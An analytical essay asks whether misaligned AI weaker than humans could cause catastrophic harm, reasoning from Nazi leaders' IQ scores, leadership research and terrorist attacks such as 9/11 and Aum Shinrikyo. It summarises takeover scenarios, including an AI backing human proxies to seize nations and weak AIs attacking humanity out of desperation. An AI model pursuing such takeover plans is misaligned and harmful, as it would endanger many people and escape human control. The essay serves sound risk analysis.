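# What catastrophic harm by people of ordinary intelligence suggests about misaligned AI below human level

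## What is the argument from dangerous humans to weak misaligned AI?

When Adolf Hitler joined the German Workers' Party in 1919, it had a few dozen members, and he had neither money nor a school diploma. By 1933 he was chancellor of Germany, and the war and genocide under his rule killed tens of millions of people. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have used careers like his to show how much harm a single mind can do by working through others. Most of them have in mind an AI far more intelligent than any human. But if a man without exceptional intelligence could cause harm on this scale, perhaps an AI that is weaker than people in important ways could do something comparable.

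A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes two ways this could arise. In specification gaming, the system learns the goal its designers wrote down, which differs from the one they meant. In goal misgeneralization, it learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it once the system is in use. Using an obedient AI to build a weapon is a separate problem, called misuse.

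A subhuman AI is weaker than a typical adult in at least some abilities that matter for carrying out a long plan, though it may be stronger in others, because AI systems do not acquire abilities in the order people do. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) noted that the systems of its day could write code and design novel drugs but struggled with simple physical tasks. In a 2016 exchange on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan's correspondent went further and claimed that an AI would have to be strictly superhuman to pass as human in an hour of unrestricted testing, presumably because a machine that matched people in their strongest abilities would long since have surpassed them in others.

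The capability floor for a given harm is the lowest level of ability at which a misaligned AI could cause it. Kaj Sotala (2018) discusses nearly the same threshold in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* and warns that it depends on the state of the world. For example, the better the world's defences against biological warfare, the better an AI must be at it to pose a major risk.

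Catastrophic harm here means thousands of deaths or more. This is a low threshold for this literature. Sotala reserves "catastrophic" for ten million deaths or more, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* is about the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The scale matters because an attack that killed three thousand people is evidence about the minimum capability needed to kill that many, but very little evidence about the minimum needed to end civilization.

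### The argument in premises

With these terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. People of ordinary general intelligence (the ability that IQ tests estimate) have caused catastrophic harm.
2. What these people had besides general intelligence did most of the work.
3. A subhuman AI could have those other things.
4. So the capability floor for catastrophic harm by a misaligned AI may lie below human level.

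Biographers and psychologists can partly settle how intelligent the perpetrators were. It is harder to establish that the harm depended mainly on factors other than intelligence, because a proper test would require knowing what the same man, with the same office and supporters, would have done with less ability. Biographies also can't settle whether a subhuman AI could have the same advantages, since that depends on the AI and on what people allow it to do.

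It also helps to judge people's general intelligence separately from their success. If the only evidence that a dictator was brilliant is that he became a dictator, his career cannot show whether he needed to be brilliant to become one.

### How writers have used the comparison

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, asks what harm a single mind much more intelligent than any human could do. Alexander argues that persuasion is a skill at which a strong enough intellect could match or exceed skilled humans, though he expects readers to picture a machine that is brilliant at technology and hopeless with people. His example of a human with this skill is Hitler, who took over a continent through oratory and an understanding of people's darkest prejudices. He also cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire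 through one post to an internet forum. He treats Hitler as a lower bound on the harm a superintelligent persuader could do, and Nakamoto as the corresponding lower bound for a superintelligent programmer with internet access.

Alexander's argument doesn't depend on whether Hitler was clever, because a superintelligence would by assumption be better at everything and so could do whatever Hitler did. The example is harder to apply to a weaker AI. Alexander attributes Hitler's rise to an extraordinary skill at persuasion. If he is right, Hitler's general intelligence may have been ordinary, but we can't infer from his case that an AI without that skill could do the same. The argument for weak AI therefore depends heavily on whether the "other things" that made the harm possible were further abilities, which a subhuman AI may or may not have, or circumstances such as an office and a staff, which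 someone could simply give it.

The forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds Lenin and Bonaparte to the list of examples and proposes a mechanism. An AI that wanted power could pick one or more human proxies, help them take over a nation, and put more effort behind those who made progress. To the objection that such men were lucky in their times, the essay replies that Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opportunity, that an AI could also wait for one, and that a smarter agent needs less luck. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that superintelligence is dangerous, but by the same reasoning a subhuman AI would need more luck than Lenin had.

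Other work on AI risk usually starts from AI that is at least as capable as people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of claims, finds 14 chains from 12 speakers in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity, and six from four speakers in which a gap in intelligence makes AI uncontrollable. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) looks for gaps in the standard argument, which she takes to be about systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a categorized database of risks, describes permanent and severe harm from misaligned AI of "human or superhuman" level.

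In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that even "merely human-level" AI could defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in population and resources. He compares the threat to a huge, fast-growing set of highly skilled humans on another planet who attack civilization using only the internet. His argument relies on the number of AIs, where the other accounts rely on superior intellect, but it still assumes that each AI is as able as a skilled person.

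Alexander's picture of progress may partly explain why weaker AI got so little attention. On a scale he made up, Einstein scores 100, the average human 98, the village idiot 90 and chimpanzees 60. In his illustration, computers reach the village idiot in 2050, the average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055. If progress is roughly like this, AI will be somewhat weaker than people for only a few years, which is a reason to worry about what comes after, though a few years is long enough for a catastrophe. This stage could also last much longer than a single scale implies, because an AI can stay weak in one ability long after it has passed people in the rest.

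Sotala comes closest to the downward argument. He thinks it is a mistake to look only at superintelligence, which is frightening because it has the particular abilities a takeover requires. A "dumb" artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broad abilities like a person's) with only those abilities would be just as concerning. He calls them crucial capabilities and discusses three: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. According to the abstract of the chapter he is summarizing, his *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, these capabilities could emerge anywhere on the path from near-term narrow AI to full superintelligence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* briefly makes the same point, that AIs need only a few specific capabilities to cause catastrophe.

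Sotala's argument also concludes that AI below human level could be dangerous, but for a different reason. Sotala's dumb AGI is dangerous because it is very good at a few things, whereas the argument from dangerous humans is about someone who was not especially good at anything an IQ test measures and became dangerous because of circumstances. Sotala does mention one example of that kind in passing, which is that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intellect. Nearly all the danger in that example comes from the person's authority, though officers would still have to be willing to carry out the order.

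### From "no smarter than us" to "weaker than us"

Alexander argues from what humans have done to what a smarter AI could do. If a person did something, then an AI at least as able in every respect, and as well placed, could do it too. This is close to a truism, though one can dispute whether an AI would be as well placed, since it starts without a body or citizenship. Extending the argument to an AI weaker than humans also requires assuming that the abilities it lacks didn't matter to the task, or that the person had more of them than the task required.

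Suppose a plot requires scores of at least 60 in persuasion and 50 in planning, and a man with scores of 90 and 55 carries it out. An AI with 95 and 60 could do it too. So could an AI with 65 and 50, even though it is weaker than the man at both. An AI with 95 and 40 would fail because its planning score is too low, even though it is more persuasive than the man. Someone who knows the man's scores and that he succeeded, but not what the plot required, cannot predict which of the last two AIs could carry it out.

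In symbols, let *a* be the person's level in some ability, *t* the level the harm requires and *b* the AI's level. The person's success shows that *a* ≥ *t* for every ability involved. If *b* ≥ *a*, then *b* ≥ *t* follows at once. If *b* < *a* for even one ability, *b* ≥ *t* needs evidence of its own. A successful human case therefore shows that the capability floor is no higher than that person's abilities, given his circumstances, and leaves open how far below them it lies. (The model is too simple in one respect. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, and helpers can supply what a leader lacks.)

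A specific weakness that did not stop a perpetrator, especially one that AI systems share, is therefore more useful evidence than an unremarkable IQ. Suppose a leader could not keep to a plan for a month, but succeeded because his staff kept to it for him. His case would be better evidence about an AI that loses track of long tasks than the cases of many leaders with average test scores.

### Possible and likely

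Catastrophes caused by people of ordinary intelligence might be taken to show that such catastrophes are possible or that they are likely, and these two conclusions are easy to confuse. One good case is enough to show that a person can cause a catastrophe without being brilliant. Extending this to AI requires the further premise that a subhuman AI could have what that person had. Cases alone, however many, cannot show that such a catastrophe is likely, because of a selection effect: a list of perpetrators leaves out everyone with the same abilities and ambitions who failed. If two thousand ordinary men tried to seize a state and two succeeded, there would be two famous biographies, but the success rate would be one in a thousand.

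Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, many attempts can make at least one success likely. A thousand independent attempts, each with a one in a thousand chance of success, have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. But attempts by AI systems might be far from independent, because systems with the same training could fail in the same way, and people would probably strengthen their defences after the first few attempts.

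The argument from dangerous humans needs all three of its premises to be true, which also limits how much confidence it can give. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes disasters that require several conditions together from disasters that any one of several conditions would cause. A conjunctive disaster is at most as probable as its least probable condition, while a disjunctive one is at least as probable as its most probable condition. The argument is conjunctive, so someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three together about 34 percent. The capability floor could still be low for other reasons, such as Sotala's crucial capabilities, so a weak argument here would not show that weak AI is safe.

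The argument also doesn't establish how many misaligned AIs would attempt anything on this scale. Hitler persistently wanted a great deal of power, and a misaligned AI might not. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that the risk depends on whether a system plans generally towards open-ended goals or relies on habits tied to particular contexts. Some misaligned systems may pose a comparatively low risk of takeover, according to the paper, though this still needs testing in complex environments. Sotala gives a reason to expect attempts even from weak systems. In his scenario, "the wars of the desperate AIs", several systems that are not enormously capable turn on humanity despite poor odds, because each expects a stronger rival to make its odds worse later. Some of them do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

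An unlikely catastrophe can deserve a lot of attention. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, describes AI with dangerous capabilities as a "low-probability but high-impact" risk. That category covers misuse, malfunction and misalignment, and includes both strong and weak systems, so the study gives no estimate for weak misaligned AI alone.

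How likely that case is depends largely on how far a machine could have four things that dangerous people had besides intelligence: position, followers, persistence and luck. Position is an office, rank or set of permissions that makes people or machines carry out one's instructions. Sotala's controller of a nuclear arsenal is an extreme example. Followers are people who knowingly work for a leader's aims. An AI may have trouble getting them, and *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, in The New Atlantis, describes a scheming intellect that cannot act directly and so must rely on an army of conspirators. Persistence is the capacity to keep pursuing an aim through failure, as Lenin did for years. Luck is the part of success that nobody arranged, such as the war that gave Lenin his opening.

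## How intelligent were these people, and how much did it matter?

Most perpetrators of catastrophic harm never took an intelligence test. The best-known exceptions are 21 Nazi leaders whom the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert tested in prison at Nuremberg, where an Allied tribunal tried them for war crimes in 1945 and 1946. Most of them scored well above average, which complicates an argument based on people of ordinary intelligence.

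### The Nuremberg scores

The Nuremberg defendants took a German adaptation of the Wechsler-Bellevue, one of the most widely used IQ tests of the time (Blazeski, 2016, *At the Nuremberg trials several Nazi leaders achieved genius-level scores*). Its scale counted 80 to 119 as normal and 128 or more as "very superior", which about 2.2 percent of the population reached. The defendants averaged 128, with scores from 106 to 143.

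Blazeski's article is a fairly weak source, because it attributes a confession by Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, to Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy. But Famous Trials, a website on well-known court cases, gives each defendant the same score as Blazeski does, and *Bats and Dancing Bears*, Najafi and Zillmer's interview about the psychological tests at Nuremberg, gives the same average. All three accounts probably go back to Gilbert's figures, so their agreement is evidence that people copied the scores correctly, but it doesn't show that the test measured the men's intelligence well. The offices and sentences in this table come from Famous Trials.

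| Defendant | Office | IQ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hjalmar Schacht | Head of the central bank, economics minister | 143 | Acquitted |
| Arthur Seyss-Inquart | Reich commissioner for the Netherlands | 141 | Death |
| Hermann Göring | Head of the air force | 138 | Death |
| Karl Dönitz | Commander of the navy | 138 | 10 years |
| Franz von Papen | Vice chancellor | 134 | Acquitted |
| Erich Raeder | Commander of the navy until 1943 | 134 | Life |
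| Hans Frank | Governor-general of occupied Poland | 130 | Death |
| Hans Fritzsche | Head of radio propaganda | 130 | Acquitted |
| Baldur von Schirach | Leader of the Hitler Youth | 130 | 20 years |
| Joachim von Ribbentrop | Foreign minister | 129 | Death |
| Wilhelm Keitel | Chief of staff of the High Command | 129 | Death |
| Albert Speer | Armaments minister | 128 | 20 years |
| Alfred Jodl | Chief of operations of the High Command | 127 | Death |
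| Alfred Rosenberg | Minister for the occupied East | 127 | Death |
| Konstantin von Neurath | Foreign minister until 1938 | 125 | 15 years |
| Walther Funk | Economics minister | 124 | Life |
| Wilhelm Frick | Interior minister | 124 | Death |
| Rudolf Hess | Deputy to Hitler | 120 | Life |
| Fritz Sauckel | Head of slave labour recruitment | 118 | Death |
| Ernst Kaltenbrunner | Chief of the security police | 113 | Death |
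| Julius Streicher | Editor of *Der Stürmer* | 106 | Death |

"Ordinary" is the wrong word for this group. On the modern IQ scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about two people in a random group of 21 would score 120 or more, but 18 of the defendants did. Still, their scores were not exceptional. In a country with 50 million adults, over a million people would reach the "very superior" level, and more than a quarter of a million would match Göring's 138. Almost none of them will ever run a ministry or organize a genocide. The first premise is easier to defend if it claims only that people whose general intelligence was not exceptional have caused catastrophic harm.

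Douglas Kelley, the prison psychiatrist, came to a similar view after five months of conversations with the prisoners. The Paris Review's *The Nazi Mind* quotes his judgement that they were "not spectacular types, not personalities such as appear only once in a century". He described them as dominant, egocentric men who had the chance to seize power, and thought one could find men like Göring behind big desks anywhere in the United States. Kelley was judging personality rather than IQ, and he had no way to check how many American businessmen would have behaved as Göring did in the same position.

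The lowest scores matter most for the capability floor. Kaltenbrunner's 113 would put him above about four in five people on the modern scale. He headed the organization that included the Gestapo, and the prosecution held him and that organization responsible for the murder of six million Jews. Sauckel, with 118, ran the programme that deported five million people for slave labour. Both men took charge of parts of a state that others had built, so their cases are good evidence of what a moderately bright official can do with a ministry behind him, but much weaker evidence of how bright someone must be to create one. Streicher scored lower still, but he was mainly a propagandist. *Anatomy of Malice*, a lecture on the Nuremberg tests (Dimsdale, 2013), reports that the Nazis found him so objectionable that they kept him under house arrest for the last years of the war.

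The defendants with higher IQ scores did not receive heavier sentences. The eleven men the tribunal condemned to death averaged about 126, and the other ten about 131. The three it acquitted all scored 130 or more. With so few people, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance, and a sentence is a crude measure of harm. None of the defendants had an IQ of 85, so we can't learn from this comparison what a man with that score would have done in Kaltenbrunner's job.

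There are reasons to doubt the scores. Gilbert had studied social psychology and had little experience of diagnostic testing, according to The Paris Review, but he spoke German, while Kelley needed a translator. Dimsdale adds that the two men had to assess fitness for trial, keep up the prisoners' morale and advise the prosecution, all while pursuing their own ambitions. The prisoners were bored and treated the tests as a contest. According to Najafi and Zillmer, they asked to try again when they got something wrong, and if Gilbert let them, some of the scores are too high. Göring was delighted with his result until he learned that Schacht and Seyss-Inquart had scored higher, and then he called the test unreliable. Still, these problems are more likely to have added a few points than to have raised a group of average men to a mean of 128.

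The choice of people is probably a bigger problem than the testing. These were senior officers and politicians, many very well educated, and three had doctorates. Careers in law, banking and the general staff favour people who do well on tests, whatever the government. The high scores may therefore reflect how Germany filled its senior posts rather than what mass murder requires. The most powerful Nazis are also missing. Göring complained that the real conspirators were Hitler, Himmler, Bormann and Goebbels, none of whom was in the dock. The claim was convenient for him, but Gilbert did not test any of the four.

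### People without scores

Courts usually order psychological assessments to find out whether a defendant is sane or fit for trial, so the reports may give only a rough judgement of intelligence. The history website PHDN reproduces an expert report on Hess, who claimed to have lost his memory. The report cites Gilbert's examination to support the view that Hess's intelligence was normal and in some respects above average, which fits an IQ score of 120.

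Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, took an inkblot test and a drawing test before his 1961 trial in Jerusalem. Psychologists have since reinterpreted his inkblot answers several times. One published analysis portrayed him as a monster, contrary to the philosopher Hannah Arendt's thesis of the "banality of evil". Neither test gives an IQ, and a method that depends so much on the interpreter would be a poor way to estimate one.

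Testers gave inkblot tests to 209 people at a war crimes trial in Copenhagen, mostly rank-and-file Nazis and Danish collaborators. In his interview with Najafi, the neuropsychologist Eric Zillmer describes the rank and file as uncreative people who solved problems in an oversimplified way and were easily influenced by authority. They may have been more ordinary than the men at Nuremberg, but they mostly carried out other people's plans, so they are not examples of an ordinary mind directing a catastrophe.

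No IQ score exists for Hitler or Stalin. Hitler left secondary school without finishing, and the Academy of Fine Arts in Vienna rejected him twice. Stalin did well at a church school and won a place at the seminary in Tiflis, but left before graduating. Pol Pot, who led the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, won a scholarship to study in Paris and lost it after failing his examinations. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping rebellion in China, repeatedly failed the civil service examinations.

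Schooling is weak evidence about intelligence. Students also fail because they are poor or bored, or because they care more about something else, as Stalin and Pol Pot did about revolutionary politics. Hitler's rejections from art school are evidence about his drawing rather than his intelligence. These records make it unlikely that the men were obviously outstanding students, but they are compatible with a wide range of IQs. Descriptions by people who knew them are hardly better evidence, because those people also knew how the men's careers had turned out. Hess was still calling Hitler a genius in a prison cell in December 1945.

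### Intelligence and leadership in larger samples

Another approach is to ask whether intelligence usually helps people gain power. In *King of the Mountain* (2002), the psychiatrist Arnold Ludwig studied twentieth-century rulers, both dictators and democrats. He argued that ruling a country, unlike most skilled work, requires no training or proven ability, and that people of very different intellects have done it. His evidence came from biographies, which are useful for learning who ruled and how they gained power, but much less useful for estimating how they would have scored on intelligence tests.

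*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, 2017) uses intelligence test scores from when Sweden tested young men for military service. Elected politicians scored higher than the population they represented, even after accounting for family background. So intelligence seems to help people win office even where it isn't required. But Sweden is a peaceful democracy where parties screen candidates and voters can remove politicians. People who gain power after a civil war or a purge may be selected very differently.

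*Intelligence and Leadership* (2004), a meta-analysis by Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies, pooled the results of many earlier studies. It found a modest positive correlation between intelligence and leadership, considerably lower than researchers had previously thought. The correlation was stronger in studies that relied on other people's impressions of a leader's intelligence than in those that used written tests. Seeming intelligent may help a leader more than being intelligent, or people may assume that their leaders are intelligent.

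A correlation of 0 means that two things have no linear relation, and a correlation of 1 means that one predicts the other perfectly. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and leadership were a modest 0.3. Differences in intelligence would account for 0.3², or 9 percent, of the variation in leadership. If you picked two people at random, the more intelligent one would be the better leader about 60 percent of the time (½ + arcsin(0.3)/π, if both traits follow a bell curve), compared with 50 percent by chance.

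The same assumptions give a picture of people at the very top. The best one in a thousand leaders would be on average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in leadership. Their average IQ would be 100 + 15 × 0.3 × 3.4, or about 115, and roughly one in seven of them would have an IQ below 100. A modest correlation is therefore what one would expect to see if most powerful people were fairly bright, few were brilliant and some were below average. (This is only an illustration. The studies behind such correlations are not about dictators, and a bell curve may be a poor description of something as rare as ruling a country.)

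Very high intelligence may even be a handicap for leaders. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton, 2017) compared the IQs of mid-level managers in multinational companies with ratings of how they led. The ratings rose with IQ up to a point and then fell. The theory behind the study is that leaders do best when they are somewhat more intelligent than the average of their group, since people may struggle to follow someone far cleverer than they are. The ratings measured how the managers came across, not what they achieved, so the study is better evidence about winning support than about planning.

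Intelligence is still necessary. Among people who have passed a driving test, differences in eyesight may barely predict who drives best, yet nobody can drive blind. Studies of leadership compare adults with other adults, nearly all of whom can remember last week's promises, recognize the person they are talking to and keep an aim in mind for years. IQ tests mostly don't measure these abilities because nearly everyone has them. So a man with an IQ of 106 has average reasoning and all the ordinary human abilities. A subhuman AI might easily outscore him yet lack one of these other abilities. His score is therefore a poor guide to how capable an AI would need to be to do similar harm, even if it is a good guide to how capable a person would need to be.

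### Patel on intelligence and power

Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts defining it in a conversation as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts the criticism and writes that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

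If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people do not have the most of it. Patel suggests that extreme power might correlate even more weakly with abstract intelligence than with height. He gives no data for this, and the Swedish scores suggest that the correlation with intelligence is real, at least for elected office. Still, his broader observation that physicists are not running the world is hard to dispute.

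The first definition wrongly counts what a person controls as part of his intelligence. Stalin could achieve far more in 1940 than in 1900, but not because he had become so much cleverer. A fairer version would measure what someone could achieve if he started with the same money, contacts and authority as everyone else. Stalin's score would then no longer increase with the size of the Red Army, but he would still do well, since he rose from poverty and defeated able rivals for control of the Soviet state.

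Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate with you. In his view, Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate and it gives him a great deal of authority. Patel thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from games such as Go and Diplomacy, because these games isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He argues that developers are making AI smarter by training it on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and that being good at those tasks is not strongly correlated with power. He doesn't deny that an AI could seek power, and he allows that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has.

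A commenter on the essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, intelligence still matters a lot for gaining power, and the careers of powerful people show only that charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power matter too. This seems right, and it fits the studies of leadership. It is also compatible with most of what Patel wrote, since he argued against treating intelligence and power as the same thing.

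Patel also notes, drawing on the economist Garett Jones, that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, but a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. He attributes this to the large benefits that a person's intelligence has for other people. Smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can coordinate to build things like semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire.

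This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. Luck has a large effect on one person's income but mostly cancels out in an average of millions of people, so average IQ and average income could be strongly correlated across countries even if nobody gained from having intelligent neighbours. A more informative test would be whether a ten-point IQ gap between two countries goes with a larger difference in income than the same gap between two people in one country. Even that would leave the direction of causation open, because rich countries can afford the schools and nutrition that raise test scores.

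Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. If he is right, a misaligned AI's intelligence matters less than how many people and machines cooperate with it. That makes it more plausible that a relatively weak AI could cause catastrophic harm if it already has such cooperation, and less plausible if it has to obtain it.

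### Social skill as an ability

Earning people's trust takes skill. The psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920) distinguished abstract intelligence, the ability to understand and manage ideas and symbols, from social intelligence, the ability to understand and manage people and "to act wisely in human relations". A politician with an unremarkable IQ may have a lot of social intelligence. If Hitler was as persuasive as Scott Alexander thinks, his school record doesn't show that his talents were ordinary.

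An AI could have this ability too. A commenter replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that human talents are spread across different people, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. The commenter adds that an AI trained on the right data could in principle combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's intuition about people, and run as thousands of cooperating instances. The commenter has a very capable AI in mind. A subhuman AI that was excellent at mathematics but clumsy with people would be more like Patel's physicists.

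Social skill is also much harder to measure than IQ, and no Nuremberg psychologist tested the defendants for it. This leaves a gap in the evidence for the second premise, that what the perpetrators had besides general intelligence accounts for most of the harm they did. Biographers can describe a leader's effect on a crowd, but they usually cannot separate his skill from the crowd's readiness to hear him.

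Even a leader with enormous authority can be bad at getting what he wants from people. The New Atlantis essay on scheming AI gives the example of Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it largely in secret and sidelined his policy and military advisers. He relied on a chain of informants, spies and senior officers who told him what he wanted to hear, and he was badly wrong about how hard Ukrainians would fight. The essay concludes that intelligence does not make people better at getting others to do what they want, and that overconfidence can make clever people worse at it.

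Yet the war Putin started has killed far more people than the thousands that count as a catastrophe here. Hitler also failed, in the end, to get most of what he wanted. Causing catastrophic harm can take much less ability than achieving a goal, especially for someone who already commands an army. An AI too weak to carry out its plans could still do great damage in the attempt, if it had comparable means.

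## What do terrorist attacks show?

Terrorists rarely have state support, so their attacks are evidence of how much harm people can do when they must find their own money and helpers. The deadliest attacks, on 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, enough to count as a catastrophe if the threshold is thousands of deaths. Two attacks in 1995 killed far fewer. In Oklahoma City, two men with very little money destroyed much of a federal building. In Tokyo, a rich religious sect with its own scientists attacked the subway but killed fewer people than the two men had.

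| Attack | People | Money | Time | Skills | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2001 | 19 hijackers, with planners and financiers in al-Qaeda | $400,000 to $500,000 | About two and a half years from approval | Flight training, living unnoticed abroad | Nearly 3,000 |
| Oklahoma City, April 1995 | Two conspirators and a friend who knew | A few thousand dollars | About seven months | Army training | 168 |
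| Tokyo subway, March 1995 | Ten men on the day, from a sect with thousands of members | Probably tens of millions of dollars for all its weapons work | Five years from its first weapons laboratory | University training in chemistry, biology and medicine | 13 (a 14th victim died in 2020) |

Timothy McVeigh, who carried out the Oklahoma City bombing, was a Gulf War veteran who had tried to join the special forces but dropped out within days. Terry Nichols, a friend from the army, helped him prepare. Neither had a university degree. Their case is about the closest in this record to ordinary people acting almost alone, and they killed 168 people, well short of thousands.

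The fullest account of the 2001 plot is the 9/11 Commission's *Final Report of the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks* (2004). Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, had an engineering degree from an American university, and the 9/11 Commission credits him with imagination, technical aptitude and managerial skill. Yet he still took his idea to Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, because he needed people, money and logistics that only a large organization could supply. Al-Qaeda provided the vast majority of the money, as the 9/11 Commission's staff found. (Much of what we know about the planning comes from interrogations of captured al-Qaeda members, and the 9/11 Commission warned that it was hard to judge whether they were telling the truth.)

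Some of the hijackers were badly suited to the work. Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, who reached California in January 2000, had spent little time in the West and spoke hardly any English, according to the 9/11 Commission. Al-Qaeda wanted them to become pilots, but they made no progress in their flying lessons, so it found other pilots and used the two men as ordinary hijackers. Because al-Qaeda could replace them as pilots, their weaknesses did not prevent a catastrophe. The Oklahoma City plot, by contrast, would probably have collapsed if McVeigh had been unable to do his part. The case of Hazmi and Mihdhar shows only that an organization can make use of weak members, since the two men did not plan the attacks and could not have done so.

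### Aum Shinrikyo and technical talent

The case of Aum Shinrikyo suggests that technical talent is not the main thing terrorists lack. The group's leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end and came to want mass killing. He had followers with scientific degrees, a great deal of money and several years in which the police mostly left him alone, yet the group was not the most dangerous of its time.

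The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* traces the sect's turn to violence to its failure in elections. The sect opened its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and began with biological weapons. Nobody noticed its attacks that year. In 1993 it tried again with a different agent, and residents complained about the smell, but no one was injured. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes the sect's biological weapons programme as the most extensive by a non-state group that anyone had uncovered, and concludes that repeated failure did not deter the sect. Its chemical attack in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 did kill eight people, and the police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured.

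The main study of why the sect did not do more harm is *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012). It draws on long interviews with senior members, some of them on death row (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Much of its explanation concerns how the sect worked as an organization. Asahara could start and fund a programme without persuading anyone, which is an advantage. But the same hierarchy distorted the work once it had begun, because followers who believed he was divine found it hard to tell him that a project was failing.

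Asahara also chose people for their devotion. A small inner circle did the secret work, sometimes in fields its members hadn't trained in, and couldn't ask outside experts to check the results. The sect spread its effort over many projects, including a scheme to manufacture rifles. Accidents and fear of the police also interrupted the work. The subway attack was a hurried attempt to prevent a police raid the leaders expected.

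Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reaches a similar conclusion in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which compares Aum with several government programmes. She argues that making bioweapons depends on practical skills that teams build by working together for a long time. A group with documents, equipment and graduates can still fail because secrecy and poor management keep those skills from developing.

Aum's record suggests that technical ability is not enough, but it is weaker evidence that ability is unimportant. The sect's scientists produced chemical weapons that killed people, which almost no other terrorist group has managed. Danzig and his co-authors think its chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggests. With more time or better judgement, the sect might have killed many more people.

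Asahara's scientists were probably more intelligent than McVeigh by any ordinary measure, yet they did less harm with far more money. This supports the AI argument's premise that harm depends mostly on things other than intelligence. But noticing failure, choosing the right people and sticking to a feasible plan, which Aum failed to do, are also abilities. Aum's case also suggests that Sotala's "dumb" AGI, if it excelled only at the science, could be far from a working biological attack unless someone else managed the project.

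### Education and the harm attackers do

Nobody has given IQ tests to a large sample of terrorists, so researchers have used schooling instead, though it is a weak measure of intelligence.

In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003), Krueger and Malečková compared 129 fighters of the Lebanese group Hezbollah who died between 1982 and 1994 with about 121,000 Lebanese people of similar age. Among the fighters whose education was known, 47 percent had attended at least secondary school, compared with 38 percent of the comparison group. The fighters were also slightly less likely to be poor (28 percent against 33 percent), though that gap could be due to chance.

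These differences are small. In their statistical model, a rise of 30 percentage points in secondary school attendance is associated with an 8 percent rise in participation in Hezbollah. When they accounted for where people lived, the effects of both schooling and poverty shrank and could be due to chance. They called the findings suggestive rather than definitive because they had education data for only 78 of the 129 fighters, and most of the 129 died in guerrilla warfare against soldiers.

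Other groups had more educated members. Krueger and Malečková list 27 members of a Jewish underground that attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s, including engineers, teachers, a chemist and a combat pilot. They also cite an older survey of more than 350 people in 18 urban terrorist groups, in which about two-thirds had at least some university training. They argue that this is because terrorism resembles a violent form of politics, and educated people take more part in politics generally. Organizations may also prefer educated recruits, especially for attacks abroad, where the attackers have to fit in.

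This is evidence about who joins, and education might still make no difference to the harm people do once they have joined. Benmelech and Berrebi (2007) tested directly whether it does in *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers*, using Israeli security reports on 148 Palestinian suicide bombers between 2000 and 2005. The bombers' average age was 21, and about 18 percent had gone beyond high school, compared with 8 percent of Palestinians.

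The clearest result is about failure. Forty-two of the 148 were caught, panicked or otherwise failed.

| | Failed or caught | Not caught |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bombers | 42 | 106 |
| Average age | 18.8 | 22.0 |
| Beyond high school | 7% | 23% |

In the model, bombers with higher education were 16 percentage points less likely to fail, more than half the overall failure rate of 28 percent. Each extra year of age lowered the chance of failure by 5 percentage points. These large effects count against the view that ability hardly matters.

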